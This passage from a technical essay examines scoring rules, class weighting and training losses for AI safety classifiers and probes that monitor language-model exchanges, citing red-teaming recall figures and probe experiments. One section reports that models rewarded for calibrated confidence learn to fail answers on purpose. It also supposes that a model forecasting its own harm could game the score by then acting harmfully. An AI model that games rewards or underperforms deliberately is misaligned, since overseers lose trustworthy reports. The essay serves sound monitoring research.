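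If the trigger occurs in one of every 10 million exchanges, 200,000 queries lower this bound by only 2%. The proof assumes that the trigger gives the evaluator no clues, but human red-teamers often have some, because a partial success can suggest what to try next.

### Scoring on the hardest known group

Evaluators can combine worst-case testing with ordinary scores by dividing harmful cases into known kinds and reporting the worst result. They would then judge Google DeepMind's Gemini probe by its 42.5% miss rate on attacks disguised as stories. A company could do the same with a proper score, for example by averaging log loss within each group of traffic and reporting the highest average.

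But a proper score used this way no longer rewards calibration in every group. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the group and the forecaster tries to limit the loss. The forecaster's best strategy is to state the true probabilities for the group, or mixture of groups, that is hardest to predict. Suppose encoded messages are harmful one time in 100 from new accounts and one time in 100,000 from established ones, and the classifier can't tell the accounts apart. To minimize the worst group's log loss, it should assign every message a one in 100 probability of harm, which is a thousand times too high for established accounts. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) likewise found that when forecasts can be ranges of probabilities, the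 best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated.

The choice of score also determines which group is the worst. Suppose every exchange in one group has a 50% chance of being harmful, and every exchange in another has a chance of one in 10,000. The first group is worse by log loss, which averages 0.69 there and 0.001 in the second group even with perfect probabilities. But at K = 9,999, the second group is worse by the loss from the company's decisions. The company flags the whole first group, for an average decision loss of 0.5 per exchange, while the second group's average is about 1 whether the company flags it or not. Verma and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee carries over to decisions only if the decision loss is consistent with the loss used for the guarantee. A company that knows K should therefore compare groups using the simple loss at its own threshold.

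Recent work has looked for other ways to protect the worst group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each group, and finds that setting thresholds well helps more than training for robustness. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) keeps the forecasts but bases decisions on the worst outcomes consistent with the forecasts' known calibration. This protects against an adversary, but fully trusting the forecasts can work better when there isn't one.

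All of these methods need someone to identify the groups first, so Classifier D's weak format would not have its own group until somebody discovered it. When red-teamers find a new weakness, the company can collect variants of it, add them to the test set, and measure recall on them as a separate group.

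## Do asymmetric scores still reward honest probabilities?

A score that treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm can still reward honest probabilities, depending on where it puts the extra weight. Honest probabilities remain optimal if the score gives some decision thresholds more weight than others. Giving harmful cases more weight rewards a classifier for overstating the probability of harm, although a developer can often undo this distortion afterwards.

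### Weighting thresholds

Let η be the true probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the classifier can observe, and let q be the probability that the classifier states. Start with the simple loss at one threshold c, where a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − η)c, and letting it through has an expected cost of η(1 − c). The difference is

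(1 − η)c − η(1 − c) = c − η,

so flagging is cheaper exactly when η is above c. Stating q = η therefore leads to the cheaper action, whatever c is.

A threshold-weighted score adds up these simple losses, each multiplied by its weight w(c). The same report is best at every threshold, so it is also best for the sum, as long as no weight is negative. A dishonest report leads to the wrong action only at thresholds between q and η, and its expected cost is

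∫ |c − η| w(c) dc, taken between q and η.

If every weight is positive, this penalty is above zero for any q other than η, so the score is strictly proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result starting from a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only if your confidence is above t. Adding up the scores from such quizzes over all values of t, with non-negative weights, gives a proper score.

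Winkler's asymmetric rule also rewards honest probabilities, although it divides the score by a different number on each side of the reference probability r. This works because the divisor depends on the forecast, not on the outcome. If η is above r, the honest report has the highest expected score among reports above r, and that score is positive, while every report below r has a negative expected score. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) extends Winkler's method to forecasts of quantities such as oil prices and proves that the result is strictly proper at every degree of asymmetry.

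### Weighting outcomes

A simpler way to make misses expensive is to multiply the log loss on harmful cases by some number W. This is called class-weighted cross-entropy, and its expected value is

−Wη ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Wη/q = (1 − η)/(1 − q), so the best report is

q = Wη/(Wη + 1 − η).

With W at 1,000, a classifier minimizes the loss by giving a probability of about 0.5 to an exchange with a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and 0.91 to one with a one in 100 chance. Weighting the Brier score this way gives the same formula.

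The distortion is easy to reverse because it only adds ln W to the log-odds. For W = 1,000, the developer subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds of every score, much like the correction for balanced training data. A company that sets W equal to K can also leave the scores uncorrected and flag everything above 0.5, which happens exactly when η is above 1/(1 + K). Applying the usual cutoff of 1/(1 + K) to uncorrected scores would count the extra harm of a miss twice. If K and W are both 9,999, that cutoff is 0.0001, and the system would flag exchanges with as little as a one in 100 million chance of being harmful.

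A single correction no longer works if the weight varies from case to case. Suppose a developer gives biological weapons a weight of 10,000 and fraud a weight of 100. An exchange with a one in 10,000 chance of involving biological weapons and one with a one in 100 chance of involving fraud both get a score of about 0.5. That may be right for deciding what to flag, since the expected harm is about equal, but nobody can recover the probabilities from the scores alone.

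### The forecaster's dilemma

If harmless cases get no weight at all, the formula gives q = 1 for any exchange with the slightest chance of being harmful. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public often judges forecasters this way, by looking only at disasters. A forecaster judged this way does best by always predicting a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

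Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated observations, each drawn from a bell curve with a different mean. The "perfect" forecaster knows each mean, while the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows each mean but adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
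| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but scores best when only the largest outcomes are counted. The same reversal happens with log loss. A proper score that emphasizes large outcomes but includes every case ranks the perfect forecaster first again, at 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575 (lower is better). The reversal also disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes.

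They found the same problem in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters changed over time forecast current-quarter growth better than a simpler model with fixed parameters, with a log loss of 0.83 against 1.04. But it did worse in roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, at 2.02 against 1.63. For inflation, its log loss was lower overall (0.05 against 0.22) but higher in the quarters with the highest inflation (0.62 against 0.48). Judged on those quarters alone, all four models they tested also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Under a proper score that emphasized the extremes, the time-varying model came first again for current-quarter forecasts of both growth and inflation.

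A test set made only of attacks creates the same dilemma for a safety classifier, because flagging everything gives 100% recall and raising every probability improves the average log loss. Including harmless cases and weighting each group by its share of real traffic fixes this. Attack-only tests are still useful for comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate, but they can't show whether the probabilities are honest.

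Grouping cases by what the classifier predicted, instead of by what happened, doesn't cause this problem. A company can safely look only at exchanges that its classifier gave a 1% chance of being harmful and check whether about one in 100 was.

### Indifference outside the range

Bounded scores avoid the forecaster's dilemma, but they don't reward honest probabilities outside their range. If only thresholds from 0.001% to 0.1% count, a classifier could assign 0.2% or 99% to an exchange with a 30% chance of being harmful, at no extra penalty. Reviewers who start with the highest probabilities would then read that exchange far too late or too early.

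Economists have a related problem when they care about only part of the range of a quantity, such as very large losses. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome can fall into a low, middle or high range, and only the middle range matters.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |
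| Forecast F | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Forecast G | 20% | 60% | 20% |

F is exactly right about the middle range, but if log loss counts only when the outcome falls there, G scores better because it puts more probability there. Scoring only how each forecast spreads its probability within the range doesn't fix this, because both spread it evenly and so tie.

De Punder and colleagues propose a fix called censoring. It keeps all the detail inside the range of interest and merges everything else into one outcome, "elsewhere", whose probability is still scored. With censoring, F's expected log loss is 0.67 and G's is 0.75. They prove that if the original score is strictly proper, only forecasts that are right throughout the range of interest get the best expected censored score. The censored score still ignores how a forecast divides probability among the outcomes outside that range.

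Censoring could help with forecasts of how many people an attack would hurt. It helps less with a classifier that only separates harmful from harmless, because with just two outcomes there are none to merge. A simpler fix for that case is to blend in a strictly proper score. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that even a small amount makes a proper score strictly proper. A company could use 99% bounded log loss and 1% Brier score. Stating 99% instead of the true 30% would then raise the expected loss by about 0.005 per exchange, so the true probability would be the only best report, though by a small margin.

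### How much a score pays for effort

A proper score rewards reporting the probabilities one believes, but it may give little incentive to improve them. Improving them takes work, such as labeling more examples or running a larger model. When harm is very rare, even a perfect detector barely improves the average score, as the first section showed.

Li and colleagues ask which proper score, with rewards limited to between 0 and 1, pays the most for information. For a yes-or-no event, the answer is in effect the simple loss with its threshold at the base rate, turned into a reward. When π is below one half, someone who finds out more and states q gains, on average,

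E[max(q − π, 0)]/(1 − π)

compared with someone who always states the base rate, where E means the average over all exchanges. A perfect detector states 1 for a share π of exchanges and 0 for the rest, so its gain is exactly π. No bounded proper score can pay it more.

Suppose the highest possible reward is $1 per exchange, and 10 of 10 million exchanges are harmful. The table shows how much more a detector would earn than a constant forecast of a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

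| Score | Perfect detector | Classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss, threshold at the base rate | $10 | $9.49 |
| Simple loss, threshold at 0.0001 | $10 | $8.50 |
| Brier score | $10 | $0.009 |

All of these incentives are tiny compared with the highest possible total of $10 million. But for the imperfect classifier, the Brier score's incentive is about a thousandth the size of the others, because it rewards the square of the stated probability and even a flagged exchange has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A company that knows K can use the simple loss at its own cost threshold and lose little of the incentive.

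In practice, people can choose how much effort to make. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who has to state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Today the expert can flip the coin as often as they like, at a price of s per flip. If the true probability is p, then after n flips, one more changes the expert's estimate by an amount with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n². The gain in expected reward is half of that variance times the curvature of the reward, which equals the threshold weight w(p). The expert stops when the gain falls to s, after about

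√(p(1 − p) × w(p)/(2s)) flips.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so the expert makes about 500 times as many flips for a fair coin as for a one-in-a-million coin. Under log loss, w(p) cancels p(1 − p), so the expert flips every coin the same number of times. A score with most of its weight near the cost threshold would encourage effort on cases where the decision is close.

The figure of 500 is only a rough guide. The theorem assumes that flips are extremely cheap, that the expert starts with no idea of the coin's bias, and that the score treats heads and tails alike. The two scores are much closer when their errors are averaged over all possible biases. Neyman and colleagues' index, which is proportional to the expert's average error, is 0.260 for log loss, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.253 for the best possible rule. The error falls only with the fourth root of the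 price per flip, so a company would have to pay 16 times as much to halve the error by raising the reward.

A company could strengthen the incentive by scoring classifiers on a test set in which half the cases are harmful. The formula by Li and colleagues then gives a perfect detector half the maximum reward instead of a millionth. The log-odds correction for balanced data would convert the classifier's probabilities on this test set into probabilities for ordinary traffic.

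### Language models trained on proper scores

A language model used as a monitor can reason about an exchange before it states a probability. Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and the models tend to become overconfident.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and the reward is

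correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They also trained a separate classifier, using log loss, to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness.

| | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier reward | Correctness reward plus separate classifier |
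|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The new reward made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar questions its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, which is a bad sign for a monitor that has to recognize new kinds of attack.

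Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If it has a probability p of answering correctly and reports p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should always try to be right. If log loss replaces the Brier score, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The model does better by failing on purpose unless p is above about 0.65.

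Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this trick. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. With the Brier score alone, its accuracy on easy math questions was 0.03%, compared with 95% under the correctness reward. With correctness plus log loss, its accuracy on questions with missing sources fell from 63% to 20% for the easiest group and from 21% to 2% for the hardest. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

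This problem shouldn't affect a monitor that is rewarded for the probability of harm it assigns to someone else's exchange, since the monitor can't change whether the exchange is harmful. It could affect a model that forecasts its own behavior. If the reward depends only on how well the model predicts whether its next action will be harmful, it can get a perfect score by predicting harm with certainty and then doing something certain to be harmful.

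Asymmetric rewards affect training even when honesty is optimal, because training rarely reaches the optimum. Tan and colleagues compared several proper rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence less than equally large underconfidence. As predicted, these generally produced more confident models. When harm is rare, log loss similarly penalizes understating the risk more than overstating it by the same amount. If the true probability of harm is 0.001, stating 0.0001 adds more than five times as much expected loss as stating 0.0019, though both are off by 0.0009. An imperfectly trained monitor would therefore tend to overstate small risks, which is probably the better mistake. But a reward with the right optimum can still train badly. One strictly proper reward that favors underconfidence cut accuracy on the easy questions of a harder math dataset from 53% to 33%.

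The format of the answer also limits what a monitor can report. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a monitor restricted to whole percentages does best by reporting one of the two nearest to its actual estimate. A one-in-10,000 chance and a one-in-a-million chance could then both be reported as zero. Tan and colleagues also suggest clipping confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% to prevent deliberate failure under one log reward, but that would hide every difference near a decision threshold of 0.0001. A monitor for rare harms should report log-odds or "one in N" instead.

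Reinforcement learning may not be necessary. *Narrow Decision Models*, a 2026 paper on models that make typed decisions, notes that when the correct labels are known, training directly on the scoring rule has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise from sampling answers. A developer with labeled exchanges could do this unless the monitor needs to learn to reason in text before answering. Neither experiment involved events nearly as rare as one in a million, so it is unclear how well either method would work for events that rare.

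### What published metrics reward

A company can raise its recall on attacks by flagging more, or lower its refusal rate by flagging less. Publishing both figures for the same threshold, rather than just one, makes these shortcuts visible. Anthropic did something similar for Constitutional Classifiers++ when it reported refusal rates together with red-teaming results.

Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC don't reward honest probabilities, even when reported together. If a developer replaced every probability with its square root and moved the threshold to match, all three would stay the same. This doesn't matter to a company that only needs to rank exchanges, but an outsider who thinks K should be ten times higher couldn't use the altered probabilities to choose a new threshold.

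To reward honest probabilities, a company could publish a threshold-weighted score that covers both harmful and harmless cases, along with the range of thresholds and the assumed base rate. It should choose all of these before seeing the results, so that it can't pick whichever range favors its classifier. It would also have to add known attacks, weighted to match the assumed base rate, to the ordinary traffic it tests on. Otherwise, in a month without any known attacks, a classifier that gives every exchange a probability of zero would get a perfect score.

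## Does changing the training loss produce a better detector?

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, every strictly proper loss leads to the true probabilities, so the choice among them makes no difference. A special loss can help only when training falls short of this ideal, such as when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, harmful examples are scarce, or training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

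Class weighting makes a classifier catch more positives at the default cutoff of 0.5, but lowering the cutoff would too. Changing the loss has therefore improved the detector only if recall is higher at the same false positive rate.

### When the model is too simple

A simple model has to make errors somewhere, and the loss influences where. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, illustrate this with simulated cases that have two features. Harmless cases center on zero for both. Of the rare cases, 90% are high on both features (about 2.3 each), while 10% are high only on the second (about 0 and 2). In a safety setting, the 10% might be disguised attacks. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so one pair of weights has to serve both groups. The figures below follow from their distributions:

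| Feature weights | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate at a recall of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58% | 24% |
| Five times as much on the second feature | 18% | 11% |

Equal weights are much better for a company that can tolerate few false alarms, because they separate the obvious attacks well. A company that has to catch 99% of attacks must also catch most of the disguised ones, so it should rely on the second feature. Moving the threshold can't turn one classifier into the other. A more flexible model could learn to detect both groups without this tradeoff.

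Glasserman and Li control the choice with a family of proper losses. If s is the log-odds that the classifier states and θ is a number between 0 and 1, the penalties are:

- Harmful: (1 − θ) × e^(−θs).
- Harmless: θ × e^((1 − θ)s).

These exponential losses belong to the beta family of Buja and colleagues, with α = −θ and β = θ − 1. When cost thresholds are low, setting θ to 0.9 gives each tenfold range of thresholds about eight times as much weight as the range above it, whereas log loss weights the ranges about equally. In the simulation, θ = 0.9 did better than 0.5 or 0.1 at high recall, but the order reversed at low false positive rates.

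The effect on real data was modest. Glasserman and Li predicted mortgage defaults in 11 successive years, setting each threshold to catch 99% of defaults in the training data. On new loans, the classifier trained with log loss cleared an average of 26% of the borrowers who did not default. With θ at 0.9, the average was 30%, and the result was better in all 11 years. Vinciotti and Hand (2022) also report in *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes* that a "local" way of fitting simple credit scorecards outperformed standard methods on banking data.

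Probes are often linear too, so they could benefit in the same way. But the gain may be smaller, because a probe with thousands of activations as inputs has far more freedom to fit the data than a classifier with two features.

### What happens as harmless examples pile up

Glasserman and Li show that, for linear classifiers, millions of harmless examples mostly do not swamp a handful of harmful ones, even if the loss does not compensate for the imbalance. They hold the harmful examples fixed and let the number of harmless ones grow without limit. The classifier's constant term falls toward minus infinity, which reflects the falling base rate, but the feature weights, which determine how the classifier ranks cases, converge to finite values.

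For log loss, the limiting feature weights β satisfy

E₀[x × e^(β·x)] / E₀[e^(β·x)] = the average x among the harmful examples,

where x is a case's list of features, β·x is its score without the constant term, and E₀ means the average over harmless cases. The same limit holds for every convex loss they consider whose threshold weight rises like 1/c as c falls, even if it also includes a power of ln(1/c). So a whole range of losses that look different in practice end up ranking cases identically.

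The formula also shows that, under log loss, the harmful examples affect the detector only through their average, so training on 100 similar attacks produces the same detector as training on a mixture of obvious and disguised attacks with the same average. A fixed class weight would not help, because counting every harmful example 50 times doesn't change their average. The exponential losses have different limits, in which each harmful example is weighted in proportion to e^(−θβ·x). The examples with the lowest scores therefore have the most influence, which is why a high θ helps with the attacks that are hardest to catch.

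Convergence can be quick. In an example with two harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones, the average feature weight had already reached its limit under both losses, which was 0.50 for log loss and 0.80 for the exponential loss with θ at 0.5.

A loss that counts only one cost threshold produces a much worse detector. Missing every harmful example adds a fixed amount to the loss, while the amount added by false alarms grows with the number of harmless examples. With enough harmless examples, flagging nothing gives the lowest loss, and all the feature weights become zero. Glasserman and Li cite a similar result for log loss with a penalty on large feature weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. Developers who train probes on very unbalanced data should therefore check how strong that penalty is.

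### When harmful examples are scarce

With limited data, a model also fits random quirks of its examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this for a large network in which only the last, linear layer is retrained. That is close to training a linear probe. They ask what weight on the rare class minimizes the higher of the two classes' error rates. The usual answer is the ratio of common to rare examples, r. In their model, the best weight is larger:

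r + (r − 1) × δ/(2b − δ),

where b is the rare class's share of the training data and δ is the number of parameters per training example. If b is 20% and δ is 0.2, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. The formula works only if δ is below 2b. If 1% of the examples are harmful, a developer would need more than 50 examples per parameter. With fewer, no weight makes the two error rates equal.

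They conclude that weighting works in this setting and beats discarding common examples. Their equations also allow a comparison that they do not make, in which the developer trains without weights and then moves the threshold. The table assumes squared-error loss and two classes whose centers are four standard deviations apart:

| Method | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|
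| No weighting, default threshold | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Discarding common examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Weight of 7 on the rare class | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| No weighting, threshold moved | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Moving the threshold works best of the four methods. Weighting lets random variation in a few rare examples dominate the fit, and discarding data is even worse. The same holds in this model at any degree of imbalance. However, the model assumes that the ideal boundary is straight, so weighting can correct only the threshold. Weighting could still help when a linear model is wrong, as with the disguised attacks.

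The poor result from discarding data agrees with what Tyagi and Heimersheim found for probes.

### Why class weights fade in large networks

A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly. To test what class weights do in that case, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Networks with different weights agreed about individual images roughly as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

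Weighting the examples matters less as training continues because log loss never quite reaches zero. Once every training example is on the correct side, the network can keep lowering the loss by making all its scores more extreme. For a confident correct answer with log-odds s, the loss is about e^(−s). Giving an example a weight of 256 has the same effect on this loss as lowering s by about 5.5, which matters when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. For linear models, the boundary provably approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the explanation to deep networks.

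Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. But the effect then also depended on the strength of the penalty, so a developer could no longer choose a weight by considering only how bad each kind of error is. Another remedy is a loss that falls more slowly than log loss as the score rises. If the loss is 1/s, where s is the score, multiplying the loss by 256 is equivalent to dividing the score by 256, which makes a difference however large the scores become. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) tested such losses on unbalanced image data and found statistically significant gains over log loss.

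In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) later explained why weights help early in training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but took until step 150 to separate common digits from rare ones and until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it made balanced progress on all three tasks by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network learns to distinguish common classes faster by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance ratio, which would be 100 times as fast at 10,000 to one. The final result is the same with or without weights.

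Safety classifiers probably fall between these cases. Developers usually fine-tune for a few passes through the data, not 1,000, so loss weights may still have an effect when training ends. The cat and dog experiment does not show whether that effect is more than a shifted threshold.

### Resampling, focal loss and logit adjustment

Resampling, another common method for unbalanced data, changes the mix of examples, which distorts the probabilities in the ways described earlier. In Glasserman and Li's mortgage data, adding synthetic defaults with SMOTE did not improve the ranking at high recall or at low false positive rates, and it lowered the overall AUROC.

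Focal loss, originally a method for finding objects in images, reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. If q is the stated probability of harm, the penalties are:

- Harmful: (1 − q)^γ × (−ln q).
- Harmless: q^γ × (−ln(1 − q)).

Focal loss is improper at γ = 2, a common choice. The score that minimizes the expected loss is then about 7.3% for an exchange whose true chance of being harmful is one in 1,000, and about 3.4% for one in 10,000. The scores still rank the two exchanges correctly, so a developer can recalibrate them. Without recalibration, a cost threshold of 0.0001 would flag nearly everything.

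Logit adjustment adds ln(b/(1 − b)) to the classifier's raw score during training, where b is the harmful share of the training data, and applies log loss to the sum. The raw score then only has to estimate the log of the likelihood ratio. In principle, the developer can still get calibrated probabilities for real traffic by adding ln(π/(1 − π)) instead, where π is the harmful share of that traffic. Without that term, the raw score is far too high, as it would be if the classifier had been trained on balanced data.

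Logit adjustment can also improve the ranking when a model has more parameters than examples. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that plain log loss fails in that setting because noise from the common examples dominates what the model learns about the rare class. Logit adjustment and a related method that adjusts the margins between classes reduced the problem.

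### The softmax-weighted loss

The clearest evidence that a loss can improve a safety classifier comes from work on a different problem. Cunningham and colleagues needed a probe that reads Claude's response token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and can stop it at any point, but their training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Plain log loss at every token would push the probe to output a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

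They therefore weight the tokens by how harmful the probe thinks they are. If z_t is the probe's log-odds at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the loss for an exchange is

Σ w_t × (log loss at token t), where w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_u/τ).

The second sum runs over all tokens u in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. When τ is very high, all tokens count equally, and when it is close to zero, only the highest-scoring token counts. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

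Suppose an exchange has 100 values of z, of which 99 are −4 and one is +4. The single high value gets 97% of the weight:

| | Average log loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange is harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |
| Exchange is harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |

The two losses evaluate the same output in opposite ways. If any score above zero triggers a flag, the softmax-weighted loss is right in both cases, because a single high score is enough to correctly flag a harmful response or wrongly flag a harmless one.

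The researchers tested this by training probes with and without the softmax weighting and the averaging over 16 tokens. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then ran the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had not used in training. Plain log loss with no averaging let the most attacks through. Adding either the weighting or the averaging let fewer through, and adding both let through the fewest. The combination also beat two losses based on the probe's highest score so far in an exchange, one of which Anthropic had proposed in 2025. Because every probe had the same refusal rate on WildChat, the improvement can't come merely from a shifted threshold.

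The weighting that the paper calls asymmetric treats tokens differently. The formula doesn't weight misses and false alarms differently, so a confident miss incurs about the same penalty as a confident false alarm. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether training should penalize misses more, but it does suggest that the loss should match the way the system uses the scores. The drawback is that an early score no longer estimates the chance that the exchange will turn out harmful. A company that wants probabilities would have to recalibrate the final score.

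### The Iris Cyber Probe

In November 2026 Reflection AI adopted a version of the same loss for the Iris Cyber Probe, the cyberattack probe mentioned earlier, which monitors the company's Beam model. Alfano and colleagues divided each session into passages ("chunks"), such as a single request or action, and labeled each one separately. They gave harmful and harmless passages equal total weight and set τ to 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary log loss on the highest-scoring token in each passage, which they call the chunk-max loss.

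They compared Iris with Kimi K3, a general language model that they prompted to read the text and score each passage. They set thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions:

| | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris is much better at locating the harm in a session, but the two are almost equal at recognizing that a session contains harm. On a separate test of isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other general models did better than Iris at low false positive rates. Iris was trained on labels made by the same process that labeled the test set, which presumably helped it match the definition of harm used in that process.

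The appendices contain no comparison with plain log loss. The researchers tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on six probe designs, and the best setting was 0.1 for three designs, 0.3 for two and 0.5 for one. They did test several other changes. The table gives a partial AUROC that covers false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1:

| Change | Before | After |
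|---|---|---|
| A network with memory instead of one that scores each token separately | 0.835 | 0.884 |
| Adding data from real use and from vendors, tested on such data | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| A label for each passage instead of one per session, tested on requests | 0.641 | 0.900 |

The tests differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The change in labels slightly lowered session-level performance, from 0.958 with whole-session labels to 0.947. Still, all three changes made a large difference without changing the relative weight given to misses. Performance was still improving at about a million labeled passages.

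### Do data and model strength matter more?

A skeptic could argue that developers should work on better data and stronger models instead of the loss. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) makes a strong case that model strength matters. The paper compares five specialized filters with six general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, both direct and disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, the best specialized filter, which itself relies on a general model, caught slightly fewer harmful prompts and flagged 18.9% of harmless ones. All six general models caught every direct question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while two of the specialized filters caught none.

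The models in that test are now old, and the filters differed from the general models in size, training data and purpose as well as in their loss. The test also left out AI companies' internal classifiers. Many of those add specialized training to a strong general model, so their success doesn't contradict the skeptic's argument.

The same explanation fits probes. Iris has about 350,000 parameters of its own, but it reads the activations of a model with 501 billion. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, and needed almost no extra computation. Retraining the model's final layer worked better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. When Cunningham and colleagues let their probe read fewer of Claude's layers, it caught fewer attacks.

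More data does not always help, and the kind of data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their training examples because adding more did not improve the probe. Replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones from a stronger classifier also made little difference, whereas changing the loss clearly helped. Alfano and colleagues' probe improved most when they added examples that resembled actual use, although these made it very slightly worse on their synthetic data.

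### An experiment that would isolate the loss

No AI company appears to have published a comparison of cost-weighted and ordinary losses for a safety classifier. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini probes only with unweighted log loss, so its results can't show how another loss would have performed.

A good experiment would change only the loss and keep the model, examples, labels and amount of tuning the same. It could compare log loss, log loss with several class weights, an exponential loss with θ near 1, and a mixture of log loss with a score that emphasizes plausible cost thresholds. The mixture is necessary because a purely bounded score ignores differences below its lower bound, so training on it alone would not correct the worst misses.

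The researchers would then recalibrate every classifier on the same held-out data. On kinds of attack absent from training, they would compare recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% and total cost at several values of K. If a loss's advantage disappeared once each classifier had its own threshold, the loss would have changed only how readily the classifier flags.

Repeating the comparison with linear probes, small networks and fine-tuned language models would help explain any advantage that remains. If the special loss was compensating for a model that was too simple, the advantage should shrink as models become more flexible. If the loss mainly speeds up learning about rare cases, the advantage should shrink with longer training instead. Each combination of loss and model would require many runs, since two runs with the same loss can differ by chance. Google DeepMind used 100 runs for each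 probe design, which would be practical for probes but probably not for fine-tuned language models.

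## Can anyone say how much worse a miss is?

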